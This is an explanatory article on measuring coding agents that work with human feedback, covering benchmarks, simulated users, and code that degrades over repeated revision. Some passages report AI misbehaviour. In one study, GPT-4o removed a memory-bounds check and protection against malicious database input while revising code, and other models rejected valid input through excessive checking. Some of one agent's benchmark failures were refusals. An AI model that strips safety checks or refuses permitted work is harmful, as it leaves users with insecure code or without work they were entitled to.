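Skilled users may object more often because they notice more. In *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026), Potts and Sudhof had a language model rate how skilfully people used ChatGPT in about 21,000 conversations up to July 2025. A failure appeared in 64% of the most fluent users' conversations, compared with 24% of the least fluent users'. This was partly because the most fluent users attempted harder tasks, which averaged 3.1 on a five-point complexity scale, compared with 1.5 for the least fluent.

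The gap in visible failures was far wider. Of the fluent users' failures, 59% were visible, compared with 12% for the least fluent group. Multiplying these shares by the failure rates gives visible failures in 38% of the fluent users' conversations and 3% of the least fluent group's. Someone who counted only complaints would therefore conclude that ChatGPT failed fluent users 13 times as often. But wholly invisible failures were less common in the fluent users' conversations, at about 14% compared with 21%.

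The rating method partly produces this result, because the model rated users as more fluent if they questioned and refined the answers. Anthropic's measure of expertise has a similar problem. It is based partly on whether the user tends to correct Claude or Claude tends to correct the user, so a finding that experts correct Claude more would be true partly by definition.

Users' expertise seems to affect results as well as complaints. Anthropic compared sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, subject and month. Novices' sessions ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for users with at least intermediate expertise. Verified success requires evidence such as passing tests, a commit or the user's confirmation. Experts may produce more of this evidence because they ask for more checks, so the real difference in success could be smaller.

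An expert can therefore get better code from an agent and still accept less of it. Suppose a novice's vague prompts produce good first outputs 60% of the time, and the novice catches 30% of the bad outputs and rejects 5% of the good ones. By the acceptance formula, the novice accepts 85% of outputs. Suppose an expert gets good first outputs 75% of the time, catches 90% of the bad ones and rejects 10% of the good ones. The expert accepts only 70%. The novice looks more satisfied, but about a third of the code the novice accepts is bad, compared with under 4% of the code the expert accepts.

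Working habits also affect the number of corrections. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) summarizes research suggesting that experienced developers rarely vibe code because they consider an agent's first output unreliable. They plan to steer and edit it over several rounds, so their correction counts partly reflect that plan. If the agent improved, they might not change the habit right away.

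### A rate per turn is not a rate per task

Tang, Chen and colleagues found 13 breakdowns per 100 user messages in code editors and 5 per 100 with command-line agents, a ratio of 2.6. If these rates hold for sessions of any length, the gap is smaller per session, because command-line sessions are longer. A typical editor session has three user messages and 0.40 expected breakdowns, while a typical command-line session has five messages and 0.26 expected breakdowns, a ratio of 1.6. For very long sessions, the expected numbers are almost equal, at 3.3 for 25 messages in an editor and 3.0 for 59 on the command line. About one session in 20 is longer than that.

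The rate per turn also depends on how a developer divides up the work. If a developer asks for three features in one message and then sends two corrections, two of the three messages are corrections, or 67%. If another developer asks for the same features one at a time and sends the same two corrections, the rate is two in five, or 40%, even though the agent made the same mistakes.

SWE-chat's 46% pushback rate applies to individual agent responses, so the share of tasks completed without any pushback could be much lower than 54%. If a task involved four responses, each with an independent 54% chance of avoiding pushback, fewer than one task in ten would be completed without any.

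### Unchecked steps that build on each other

The same multiplication applies when an agent works through many steps with nobody checking. If each of ten steps has a 90% chance of being right and the result depends on all of them, the whole job has a 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, chance of being right. At 99% per step, the chance is 90% for ten steps and 61% for 50. A success rate that seems fine when someone reviews each step can therefore be far too low for a long unsupervised run.

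This calculation assumes that mistakes are permanent, but agents can also repair them, as the shop developer's agent did with the misspelled column name. Suppose each step has a 10% chance of breaking working code and a chance r of fixing broken code. If p is the chance that the code works after one step, the chance after the next is 0.9p + r(1 − p). With r at 0.5, the code has an 83% chance of working after ten steps. With r at 0.1, the chance is 55%, still well above the 35% without repairs.

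Agents mostly fix mistakes that leave a visible sign. On a long run, an agent may fix most of those while the others accumulate, so the finished code can pass every test and still be wrong in several places.

The odds also change if errors cluster in certain projects. Suppose agents get 98% of steps right in half of a team's projects and 82% in the other half. The average is still 90%, but 48% of ten-step runs succeed, compared with 35% if every project had the 90% rate. Runs succeed 82% of the time in the easy projects and 14% in the hard ones, so it would help the team a lot to know which kind it has.

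### What a team should log

Most of these problems come from missing records, and a team can keep better ones without much effort.

| What to record | Why |
|---|---|
| A task number that carries over between sessions and pull requests | To count corrections per task rather than per turn |
| Every task started, including those that someone abandoned or finished by hand | To keep failures in the denominator |
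| The type and expected size of the task, noted before the agent starts | To compare like with like as people delegate harder work |
| A copy of the first output, and whether the reviewer accepted it unchanged | To calculate the first-round acceptance rate and check it later |
| The reason for each correction: an error, an unstated requirement, a change of mind or taste | To separate the agent's mistakes from other changes |
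| Who reviewed the output, and whether they read the code, ran it or only looked at the test results | To tell a reliable agent from a lenient reviewer |

These records don't reveal how many bad outputs the reviewer missed. For that, a second person needs to re-examine a random sample of first outputs without knowing the original decision. The sample should include rejected outputs as well as accepted ones. If b is the share of accepted outputs that turn out to be bad, and h is the share of rejected outputs that turn out to be good, then:

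g = a(1 − b) + (1 − a)h

In the example with 1,000 tasks, 60 of the 690 accepted outputs were bad and 70 of the 310 rejected ones were good. The formula gives 0.63 + 0.07 = 0.70, which is the true share of good outputs, and using it doesn't require knowing d or f in advance.

If the second reviewer finds four bad outputs among 50 accepted ones, the best estimate of the share that are bad is 8%, but with a sample this small, the true share could plausibly be from 3% to 19%. The second reviewer will miss some faults too, so the team should also trace later bug reports back to the tasks that caused them.

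A more direct way to measure d is to plant errors and see whether reviewers find them. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes an experiment of this kind, in which participants used a coding agent to write short Python functions and some of the agent's code contained an error. Blatant errors made the visible checks fail, and silent ones did not. A team could run a similar exercise on code that it never merges. Most of the planted errors should be silent, because automatic tests would catch the blatant ones without a reviewer.

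## How much does informed feedback improve an agent's code, round by round?

In *UserSWE* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026), eleven coding agents solved an average of about 18% of bug-fixing tasks on the first turn and 72% by the end of the session, with a simulated user giving feedback after every attempt. Some of the improvement came from agents repairing mistakes once the user pointed them out, and the rest came from the user supplying facts that the first request left out. An agent working unsupervised would get neither kind of help, but a team could supply much of the missing information by writing a better request.

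### How a benchmark keeps the user constant

Developers give different feedback, so a benchmark uses the same simulated user for every agent. Each agent starts with only part of the information it needs to pass the hidden tests. After each turn, the simulated user reports a fault or reveals another requirement, and the agent continues from the code it has already changed. The session ends when the code passes or the agent reaches the turn limit.

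UserSWE fixes in advance which facts the user may reveal about each task and how the user behaves on each turn. The user might describe a symptom precisely on one turn, then complain vaguely or blame the wrong part of the code on the next. The mix of behaviors comes from 20,859 real sessions with a commercial coding assistant.

One task asked for a way to turn generated dates into text. The session took three turns:

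1. The user says that the date object can't be saved as JSON, a common data format, and that an option to return text would help. The agent adds one that always uses the same date format. The tests of existing behavior pass, but the tests of the new feature fail.
2. The user says that the format has to be selectable. The agent lets the option accept a format. The same tests fail.
3. The user reports that calls using an argument named "pattern" still don't work. The agent adds the argument, and every test passes.

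After each turn, one language model reads the test results and writes a verdict and the user's next message. A second model, from a different company, can rewrite both before the session continues. The final score is (K + 1 − k)/K, where K is the turn limit and k is the number of turns used. The agent used three of the five turns allowed for this task, so it scored (5 + 1 − 3)/5 = 0.6. It would have scored 1 for succeeding on the first turn, 0.2 for succeeding on the fifth, and 0 for failing. A turn that leaves the code unchanged counts as half a turn, so asking a useful question lowers the score less than a failed attempt does.

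On the first two turns, the agent did what the user asked. The tests failed because they used an argument name the user hadn't mentioned. The project already used that name, so a more thorough agent might have found it without help. It is hard to say whether the last round of feedback corrected a mistake or supplied missing information.

### Success on the first turn and at the end

Three other benchmarks use different kinds of simulated user. *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) took 75 tasks with complete instructions and had a terse, demanding simulated colleague reveal the instructions bit by bit while inspecting the agent's files. *SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt 109 tasks from recorded sessions, 48 of them from SWE-chat. Its simulated user raises the original user's requests and objections only when the new agent's work calls for them. *SWE-JOURNEY*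 (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) created 30 long projects with about 20 subtasks each. Its simulated user works through a hidden checklist and leaves if its confidence score, which changes after each round, reaches zero.

| Benchmark | Tasks and models | Before any feedback | At the end | Length of session | Where improvement slows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UserSWE | 72 tasks, 11 agents | 10–32% of tasks solved | 57–82% | 3–4 turns | After turn five, when most tasks reach their limit |
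| SWE-INTERACT | 75 tasks, 5 models | 21–51%, with complete instructions | 15–27% | 3–15 exchanges | Unknown, because the tests run only at the end |
| SWE-Together | 109 tasks, 7 models | Not measured | 40–63% | 1.4–2.2 corrections | Not measured |
| SWE-Journey | 30 projects, 13 models | No score for the first turn | 30–52% of new-feature tests passed | 15–21 turns | Gains average 3.5 points after the user considers a stage finished |

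Only UserSWE runs the hidden tests after every turn, so it shows most clearly how the success rate rises over successive turns. The table below shows the percentage of tasks solved by the end of each turn.

| Agent | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Turn 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 31.9 | 47.2 | 62.5 | 66.7 | 75.0 | 76.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 25.0 | 56.9 | 66.7 | 76.4 | 79.2 | 80.6 |
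| GPT-6-Astra | 12.5 | 38.9 | 55.6 | 70.8 | 77.8 | 81.9 |
| Kimi-K3 | 18.1 | 27.8 | 36.1 | 44.4 | 51.4 | 56.9 |
| Average of all eleven | 17.8 | 38.5 | 51.4 | 61.9 | 69.0 | 71.8 |

The average gain falls from 21 points on the second turn to 7 on the fifth, mainly because fewer unsolved tasks remain. On each of those turns, the agents solved between 19% and 25% of the remaining tasks, which is close to what would happen if every attempt had the same chance of success.

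The curve then flattens abruptly, mostly because the 50 single-bug tasks have a limit of five turns. The other 22 tasks involve two linked bugs and run for up to eight turns, so only they can add to the total after turn five. It is unknown whether a sixth or seventh turn would have solved more of the single-bug tasks.

The two-bug tasks also lower the first-turn results. The user doesn't mention the second bug until the agent has fixed the first, so no agent can finish these tasks in one turn. Without them, the average first-turn success rate rises from 18% to 26%, and Claude Fable 5.1's rises from 32% to 46%. On a separate set of 42 ordinary benchmark tasks, where agents get the full problem description at the start, Claude Fable 5.1 solved 78.6%. Because the tasks were different, the gap doesn't precisely measure how much an incomplete request lowers the success rate, but the effect could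 be large.

Raghavendra and colleagues measured that effect more directly by running the same tasks both ways. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 50.7% of them when it had the complete instructions and 26.7% when the user revealed the instructions gradually. With gradual instructions, it also took about three times as many steps, and the average cost rose from $5.09 to $11.80. GPT-5.5's success rate fell by a similar amount, while the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell only from 21% to 19%.

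The agents usually found out what the user wanted. A scoring model compared each version of the code with a list of the task's goals, and for three of the five models, the final versions addressed more than 90% of the goals on average. But addressing a goal is easier than implementing it correctly. The researchers classified the reasons for failure in 287 unsuccessful sessions, and technical bugs and forgotten requirements each made up about a third. Another 12% were requirements that the simulated user never mentioned, which is a flaw in the benchmark.

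In SWE-Journey, all eleven models did better in conversation with a simulated software architect than when given every requirement at once. They did worse than with complete instructions when the simulated user was a new developer, a product manager or someone who doesn't code. One possible reason for the difference from SWE-INTERACT is that SWE-Journey's simulated user can check whether the code passes a subtask's tests, while SWE-INTERACT's can only read files and changes. SWE-Journey's projects are also much longer, so an agent may struggle to keep track of all the requirements at once.

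The kind of user mattered more than the number of turns. Sessions with new developers and with architects both averaged about 26 turns, yet the agents passed 36% of the new-feature tests with the new developers and 79% with the architects. With non-coders they passed only 23%, but those sessions were shorter, at about 14 turns, and a user who leaves early presumably never asks for some of the tested features.

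SWE-Together provides some support for judging agents by how many corrections they need. Across its seven models, those that needed fewer corrections per session tended to solve more tasks (correlation −0.92). The simulated user follows the same script for every model, so different users' habits can't explain this pattern. But the best and worst models were less than one correction per session apart. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, needed 1.38 and still solved only 63% of tasks, while the worst, MiniMax-2.7, needed 2.17 and solved 40%.

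The 63% is an average over two runs of each task, and Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded both times on only 52% of tasks. The standard is also imperfect. A language model judges the final code against a list of goals, and only 78% of the original sessions' solutions passed when the researchers submitted them. Some of the goals, such as explaining a change to the user, can't be met in code.

### What the feedback tells the agent

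Feedback can leave the agent with almost all of the work or almost none of it. In the case of the shop's export button, it could take any of these forms:

| Kind of feedback | Example | What the agent still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Bare failure | "The export is wrong." | Find the fault, its cause and a repair |
| Error message | "Unknown column: order_dat" | Correct the name |
| Symptom | "Orders from the last evening of the month are missing." | Find the cause and a repair |
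| Diagnosis | "The export ignores the shop's time zone." | Work out the repair |
| The fix | "Convert the start and end of the month to the shop's time zone before selecting orders." | Carry out the instruction |

A chart of success by round would count a success the same way whether the agent was told only that its code had failed or was told how to fix it. In the first case, the agent did nearly all the debugging itself, while in the second it mostly showed that it can follow instructions.

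Even very small models can use a precise error message. *Feedback Over Form* (2026) tested models with one to three billion parameters and found that they often fixed undefined names and syntax errors, because the message identified the problem and its location. They rarely fixed logic errors when the message only reported a symptom, such as "expected 5, got 3." Larger models can work out more from a symptom, but these logic errors are harder for them too.

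*Beyond the Verdict* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of feedback on problems from the USA Computing Olympiad, a programming contest. Two models started from the same programs and could revise each one up to eight times. On the hardest problems, GPT-OSS-120B's starting programs averaged 12.8 points out of 100. Its average best score was 28.5 when it was given only its previous code, 35.5 when it also got the official verdict and score, and 39.1 when a specially trained reviewing model gave it a verdict and a diagnosis.

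So more than half of the total gain required no outside information. Part of that gain comes from choosing the best of several versions, which requires a reliable judge. When the researchers kept the eighth revision made without feedback instead of the best one, the other model, Qwen3.6-35B, scored lower than it had at the start.

Feedback with both a verdict and a diagnosis gave the best result after eight revisions in five of the six combinations of model and difficulty. The reviewing model's diagnoses also contained a lot of the solution. Three competitive programmers checked a sample of them. Of the 163 diagnoses that correctly identified a bug, 82% located its cause and 54% suggested a fix.

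The difference was even larger for older models. In *ConvCodeWorld*, Han, Hwang and colleagues (2025) gave models up to ten rounds of feedback on 1,140 Python problems. GPT-4 solved 46% without feedback, 71% with output from a full set of tests, and 90% with advice from a simulated expert. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, a much smaller model, improved only from 35% to 38% with test output, but reached 83% with the expert's advice. But the simulated expert was GPT-4o with access to a correct solution. Han and colleagues checked that it didn't leak the code, though it could still describe what to change.

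Without a person, the agent gets only error messages and test results. A team could estimate how much of its reviewers' work an agent could take over by noting in its log of corrections what kind of feedback the reviewer gave each time. Tasks that succeed after a pasted error message are good candidates for self-correction, but if the agent succeeds only after a reviewer has found the cause, that is weak evidence that it can work alone.

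### Two older findings, checked against newer models

Han and colleagues found that weaker models with good feedback could beat stronger models without it. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B reached 83% with expert feedback, while GPT-4o, the best of the main models at the first attempt, reached 51% on its own.

In UserSWE, too, a weaker agent with feedback outperformed a stronger one without it. Kimi-K3 had the lowest final success rate of the eleven agents, but its 57% after feedback exceeds Claude Fable 5.1's first-turn rate of 32%, or 46% when the two-bug tasks are left out. A cheaper agent with a well-informed reviewer can therefore be a better choice than the strongest agent with none, though paying for the reviewer's time may make it cost more overall. Stronger agents also benefit from feedback.

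The second finding was that models that solve more problems on the first attempt may solve fewer in the end. GPT-4o solved 51% of problems on the first attempt and GPT-4 solved 46%, but with expert advice GPT-4 eventually solved 90% and GPT-4o 82%. Similarly, in UserSWE, Claude Fable 5.1 solved the most tasks on the first turn, but GPT-6-Astra rose from near the bottom to solve the most by the eighth.

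That reversal is only weak evidence of a general trade-off. The two agents were only four tasks apart, and some of Claude Fable 5.1's failures were refusals. Claude Opus 5 did well on both measures, with the second-highest first-turn success rate and the fewest turns on average. In SWE-Together, the models that needed fewer corrections generally solved more tasks.

An agent's success on the first turn is a weak guide to how it will do with feedback. Across UserSWE's eleven agents, the correlation between success on the first turn and success by the eighth is only about 0.3. A team planning to remove its reviewers therefore shouldn't choose an agent by its final score, which is an equally weak guide to how the agent does without feedback.

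The best model can also depend on how detailed the opening request is. When Kim and colleagues compared five models using recorded sessions, GPT-6 Sol ranked first on tasks with a detailed opening request, and Claude Opus 5.5 ranked first on tasks with a brief one.

### How closely simulated users resemble real ones

Wu, Zhao and colleagues showed four annotators pairs of sessions, one with a real user and one with a simulated user, and asked which was real. The annotators mistook the simulated user for the real one 46% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The simulated messages may still differ from what a particular developer would have said at that moment.

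Kim and colleagues compared simulated replies with what the real users had written at the same point. They rebuilt the simulators from SWE-Together and SWE-INTERACT and looked for errors in complete replays of 89 sessions. In 96% of replays, SWE-Together's simulator let the agent continue at least once where the real user had stepped in, which would make correction counts too low. In 70% of replays, SWE-INTERACT's simulator asked for work that the real user never requested, which would make sessions too long.

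Kim and colleagues also ran each session with two versions of the same agent, one told to repeat the actions that the real user had objected to and the other told to avoid them. The second version should finish more of the work or need fewer messages. It came out ahead in 56% of comparisons with SWE-Together's simulator and 51% with SWE-INTERACT's, neither of which was clearly better than chance. With their own simulator, it came out ahead in 66%. They had an interest in that result, and a language model labelled the errors, but the test suggests that some simulated users barely react to mistakes that bothered real ones.

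Simulators seem to detect when a person would object more reliably than they convey what that person wants. *TellOnce* (2026) compared one simulator with the judgments of five researchers. The simulator recognized 95% of the cases in which a researcher would have corrected the agent, but its messages conveyed the researcher's preference only 67% of the time.

The results also depend on which model plays the user. In SWE-INTERACT, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 22.7% of tasks when Claude Opus 4.7 played the user and 30.7% when GPT-5.5 did. GPT-5.5 inspected the agent's work more often and gave more detailed criticism. The gap amounts to six of the 75 tasks, so some of it could be chance. Differences of a few points between agents mean little when changing the simulated user can shift a score by as much.

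Testing with an idealized user can make agents look better. Wu, Luo and colleagues replaced their changeable user with one who always described the symptom clearly and suggested the right cause. Three of the four agents they tested scored higher, by 0.02 to 0.08 on the 0-to-1 scale, and one scored slightly lower. Only 19% of the real sessions even opened that way, so such users are rare.

In the largest comparison with real people, 451 people and 31 language models played the customer in the same 165 customer service tasks (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*). Here too, the simulated users made the job too easy. They gave more information at the start, cooperated more and objected less when the agent made a mistake, and agents succeeded more often with them. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found a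 more mixed pattern in online shopping, where simulated users overstated agents' performance on moderately difficult tasks and understated it on hard ones. Programming may be different, partly because developers can run the code.

Simulated users can also be far more diligent than real reviewers. In one SWE-INTERACT session, the simulated user ran 332 commands to inspect the agent's work. In UserSWE, the simulated user keeps asking for changes until the hidden tests pass or the turns run out, so it effectively never misses a fault the tests can detect. A real reviewer may accept the code after the second turn, when it looks finished, and never get to the later rounds, where much of the improvement happens.

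SWE-Journey gives a rough idea of how much this could matter, because its simulated users decide when a stage of the project is complete. At that point, the code passed 78% of the new-feature tests if the user was an architect and 20% if the user was a non-coder.

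## Can repeated revision make code worse?

Revision can make code worse, especially when nobody checks the parts that already worked. Suppose the shop developer asks the agent to leave refunded orders out of the spreadsheet, and the agent removes them in a function that the shop's tax report also uses. The change corrects the spreadsheet but makes the tax report wrong, and she accepts it because she opens only the spreadsheet.

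In the experiments that show the most harm, the user adds requirements, reveals more of the task or asks for unspecified improvements, but never tells the model what it got wrong. Those results are better evidence about code that an agent keeps changing by itself than about code revised after a developer points out real mistakes. That kind of feedback helped agents a great deal in UserSWE.

### Changes that break earlier work

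Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations*, had six models write short Python functions for 542 tasks. They then made the same seven follow-up requests for every task, such as to reject invalid input, accept numbers written as text, and store results for reuse. After each turn, they reran the original tests. On 40–73% of tasks, depending on the model, the final code passed fewer of those tests than the first version. GPT-4o's average pass rate fell from 90% to 72%, and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B's fell from 76% to 32%.

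In a sample of 384 failures, 56% came from new code that conflicted with earlier behavior, and 21% from the model losing track of a requirement. The most common single fault was excessive checking, where the model was asked to reject invalid input and also rejected input that the function was supposed to accept.

These are older models, and they answered in a chat where they couldn't run tests. To see how much testing would help, the researchers added a program that reran the tests after each turn. If the pass rate had dropped, the program gave the model its last working version and one more try. DeepSeek-V3's final pass rate rose from 76% to 88%, and every other model improved too. Reminding the models of all the earlier requirements helped less consistently. The setup was generous because the program used the same tests that determined the score. Few real projects have tests for everything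 that matters, and the shop might have none for its tax report.

### Wrong assumptions that stay in the conversation

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete instructions for six kinds of task into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. Across 15 models, average performance was 39% lower than when the models got the full instructions at once. GPT-4.1's success rate at writing Python functions fell from 97% to 73%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 97% to 68%. The models kept about 95% of their original performance when all the pieces arrived as a list in one message, so the rewording that came with splitting the instructions explains little of the drop.

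The models tended to answer too early. They filled gaps in the request with guesses and kept building on those guesses even after the user supplied the real requirements. Their best attempts got only somewhat worse, but the gap between good and bad attempts at the same task more than doubled. A developer who gives requirements one at a time may therefore get a good result on one attempt and a poor one on the next.

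Translation was an exception. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did about as well when they got a document two sentences at a time as when they got it all at once, presumably because they could translate each part separately. If so, requesting independent features one at a time should be safer than revealing requirements that change each other one at a time.

The simulated user never said that an answer was wrong, which a real developer would. The models are also old by now, and follow-up studies from 2026 have mixed results:

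- In *Found in Conversation* (2026), which used math problems, models still did at least 31% worse when the problem arrived in pieces. Special training recovered 75–100% of the loss.
- *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested systems that look up documents before answering. Most did worse over several turns, but at least one model kept nearly all of its performance.
- In *FronTalk* (2026), which covers web page design, GPT-4o did better over several turns, while Qwen3-Coder-480B did better with everything in one prompt.

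The evidence on coding agents also conflicts. Giving instructions gradually hurt performance in SWE-INTERACT but helped when the instructions came from SWE-Journey's simulated architect. The problem persists in recent models, but it depends on the model and on who gives the instructions.

### Patches instead of redesign

A program can also pass its tests while becoming harder to change. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 36 programming problems that grow in stages called checkpoints, 196 in total. In one problem, the agent first builds a tool that searches Python files for text. Later checkpoints add other programming languages, searches based on code structure, and automatic fixes. The agent has to extend its own earlier code and never sees the tests.

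None of the 15 models completed a whole problem. The best, GPT-5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of checkpoints. This standard is harsh because each checkpoint includes the tests from all earlier ones, so one early mistake can make a model fail every later checkpoint. GPT-5.5 passed all the tests of new behavior at 28.1% of checkpoints, and all the tests of the main features at 66.8%.

Orlanski and colleagues measured two kinds of deterioration. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicated or match known wasteful patterns. Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions that are already very complex. To calculate it, they give each function a weight:

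weight = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

Cyclomatic complexity is the number of independent paths through a function, which grows with every "if" and loop. Erosion is the share of the program's total weight in functions with a complexity above 10. For example, a function with a complexity of 16 and 100 lines has a weight of 16 × √100 = 160. Suppose the rest of the program is four functions, each with a complexity of 4 and 25 lines. Their combined weight is 4 × 4 × √25 = 80, so erosion is 160/240, or 67%, which is close to the agents' average.

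| | Agents' programs | Human-maintained projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average verbosity | 44% | 19% |
| Average erosion | 68% | 34% |
| Typical rise in verbosity per step | 1.4 points | 0.2 points |
| Typical rise in erosion per step | 2.6 points | 0.5 points |
| Verbosity rose over time | 75.5% of programs | 68% of projects |
| Erosion rose over time | 77% of programs | 53% of projects |

The human figures come from 473 public Python projects, where code also gets more verbose over time, but more slowly than the agents' code. The rates per step aren't strictly comparable, because a step is a whole new set of requirements for the agents and a sampled commit for the human projects. The people also didn't work on the same 36 problems as the agents.

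One of Claude Opus 4.7's programs shows how the erosion happens. Its main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints. It first used a standard Python tool to read the user's options, but by the end the agent had replaced the tool with a handwritten loop that repeated nearly the same code for each of seven options. A programmer would normally write that code once and reuse it.

Whether messy code causes failures is less clear. Erosion had almost no correlation with the pass rate at the next checkpoint (−0.02). Program length was a somewhat better predictor of failure (−0.21) and a much better predictor of cost (0.50). The average cost of a checkpoint more than doubled between the start and end of a problem. But no problem had more than eight checkpoints, and the benchmark doesn't measure how hard the code would be for a person to understand.

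Agents told to avoid bloat and oversized functions wrote cleaner code from the start, but in most cases the code still deteriorated at about the same rate as without the instruction. The instruction also lowered the share of checkpoints at which GPT-5.5 passed every test, from 14.8% to 9.2%.

TechRadar's *What AI coding benchmarks still miss about software quality* describes an earlier version of the benchmark, which had 20 problems and 93 checkpoints. The best agent fully passed 17.2% of the checkpoints. Newer models have made little progress on the current version. On the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Software Engineering*, GPT-6 Astra passes every test at 16.3% of checkpoints, three more checkpoints than GPT-5.5. Its erosion is 56%, well above the human average, but its verbosity is 16%, slightly below the human average if the leaderboard defines verbosity as the paper does. Claude Opus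 5.5 scores 14.3%, with 70% erosion and 35% verbosity.

### Asking for improvements to code that works

A request to "make this code better" gives the agent a reason to change code that may have nothing wrong with it. To test the effect of repeating such requests, Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025), in *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, started with ten pieces of C and Java code that had passed a security review. They had GPT-4o revise each one ten times in a row under each of four prompt styles, which asked for more speed, more features, better security, or just better code. This produced 400 samples.

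Critical vulnerabilities rose by 37.6% after five rounds. The starting code had no known vulnerabilities, so this increase must be relative to a later round, which the researchers don't identify. The average number of vulnerabilities per sample, which is easier to interpret, rose from about two after the first round to about six in rounds eight to ten.

Specific requests often did more harm than vague ones. Over ten rounds, requests for features led to 158 vulnerabilities, requests for speed to 124, vague requests to 67 and requests for security to 38. New features require new code, and faster code sometimes leaves out safety checks. In one case, GPT-4o responded to a request for speed by removing a check that kept a program within its assigned memory. In another, it responded to a vague request by simplifying a database query, removing the protection against malicious input.

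Nobody read the code between these rounds, reported flaws or stopped the revisions when the code was good enough, and GPT-4o didn't receive the security scanners' findings. The result is also dated, because GPT-4o is from 2024 and is far weaker than current models. The vulnerabilities in SWE-chat's vibe-coded commits show that security is still a problem, but they don't show that repeated revision causes it.

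Shukla and colleagues recommend at most three rounds of revision in a row without human review. Their data support reviewing early, but they don't establish three rounds as the right limit for other models. A better rule is to ask for a revision only when there is a specific problem to solve.

### Current models that improve with feedback

Newer models can gain a lot from feedback even when no person provides it. In *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (November 2026), Chen, Zhu and colleagues had coding agents write programs for simulated robot arms. The five tasks included hanging up a wrench and plugging in a USB-C cable. After each round, the agent received an automatic report on what the robot had done and revised its program. The researchers then measured success on ten object arrangements the agent hadn't seen.

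| Model and setting | First program | After one round | After two rounds | Total gain (points) | Typical lines changed per edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, high | 41% | 62% | 81% | 40 | 156 |
| Claude Opus 5, xhigh | 45% | 64% | 74% | 29 | 113 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 44% | 57% | 64% | 20 | 196 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 33% | 41% | 53% | 20 | 35 |
| Claude Opus 5, low | 57% | 67% | 74% | 17 | 150 |
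| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 74% | 77% | 10 | 54 |
| Kimi K3 | 39% | 43% | 46% | 7 | 88 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 38% | 43% | 44% | 6 | 30 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 43% | 47% | 48% | 5 | 63 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 45% | 46% | 46% | 1 | 27 |

A program written by a person scored 82%. Several models started at about the same level and then diverged, so a good first attempt didn't guarantee good repairs. Models that made larger edits generally gained more, which suggests that the weaker ones were adjusting details when the program needed a new approach. GPT-6 Sol was an exception, because its whole gain came from small edits to the USB-C program.

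The scores understate how often revision makes code worse, because each run's score was its best result so far. A separate rule compared each new program with the best earlier one and discarded 18% of the edits for making the program worse. The agents improved partly because they could return to a better version.

The reports also had to help the agent find the cause of a failure. In a separate test, Claude Opus 5 started with programs that succeeded only 3% of the time. Success rose to 25% with a report on each attempt as a whole and to 52% with a report on each step. When the robot failed to hang up the wrench, the agent with whole-attempt reports kept changing the final movement, although the error was an earlier misjudgment of where the wrench's ring was. That agent succeeded 7% of the time on the task, compared with 90% for the agent with step-by-step reports.

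### Another correction, a fresh start or a person

None of these studies compares all three options on the same tasks, so the choice between them is partly a matter of judgment.

Another correction makes sense when the developer can describe a specific fault and the rest of the program still works. A few failed rounds aren't enough reason to give up. In UserSWE, agents were about as likely to solve a still-unsolved task on the fifth turn as on the second, though they had an informed user. The developer should rerun the earlier tests after each round. If something has broken, going back to the last working version and repeating the request is usually better than patching the new fault.

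Starting over is better than further revision when the agent keeps returning to a wrong assumption. In Laban and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o succeeded 59% of the time when requirements came in pieces, 77% when the user restated all of them at the end of the same conversation, and 91% when they all came in the first message. It had the same information in the last two cases, so the earlier attempts in the conversation probably lowered its success rate.

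Laban and colleagues suggest asking the model to summarize everything the user has told it, then starting a new conversation with that summary. The developer should read the summary first, because it may list the model's own guesses as requirements.

Bad decisions stay in the code when a developer starts a new conversation. SlopCodeBench's agents started a new conversation at every checkpoint, and their programs still deteriorated. If the design is wrong, the developer also has to discard some of the code or ask for a redesign.

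Discarding code can be a mistake too. Chen and colleagues had some agents first write programs that used the exact positions of objects, then adapt them to camera images. Other agents used camera images throughout. The first group mostly kept its original designs, which helped on some tasks, such as threading (86% success, compared with 2% for the other group), and hurt on others, such as hanging up a wrench (16%, compared with 63%). So the developer should ask whether the existing design suits the new requirement, however many rounds it took to produce.

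If an agent responds to clear feedback with only small, ineffective changes, switching to a different model may help more than another round of feedback. The same kind of report raised Claude Opus 5's success rate by 17 to 40 points and Claude Sonnet 5's by one point.

A person should write the code when making the change takes less time than explaining it. Developers seem to have done this often with Copilot's pull requests. It also makes sense for a person to write, or at least design, the parts where a mistake would be serious and hard to notice, such as the rules for who can see customers' data. In the shop's case, once the developer finds the refund filter in a shared function, she can move it into the export code herself in a minute or two.

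## What do measurements of AI autonomy on software tasks measure?

METR, a research nonprofit, tests how well coding agents do without human help. It reports a time horizon for each agent, which is how long a person would take to do the tasks that the agent is expected to complete at a given success rate. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has a horizon of about 12 hours at 50% success and about 70 minutes at 80%.

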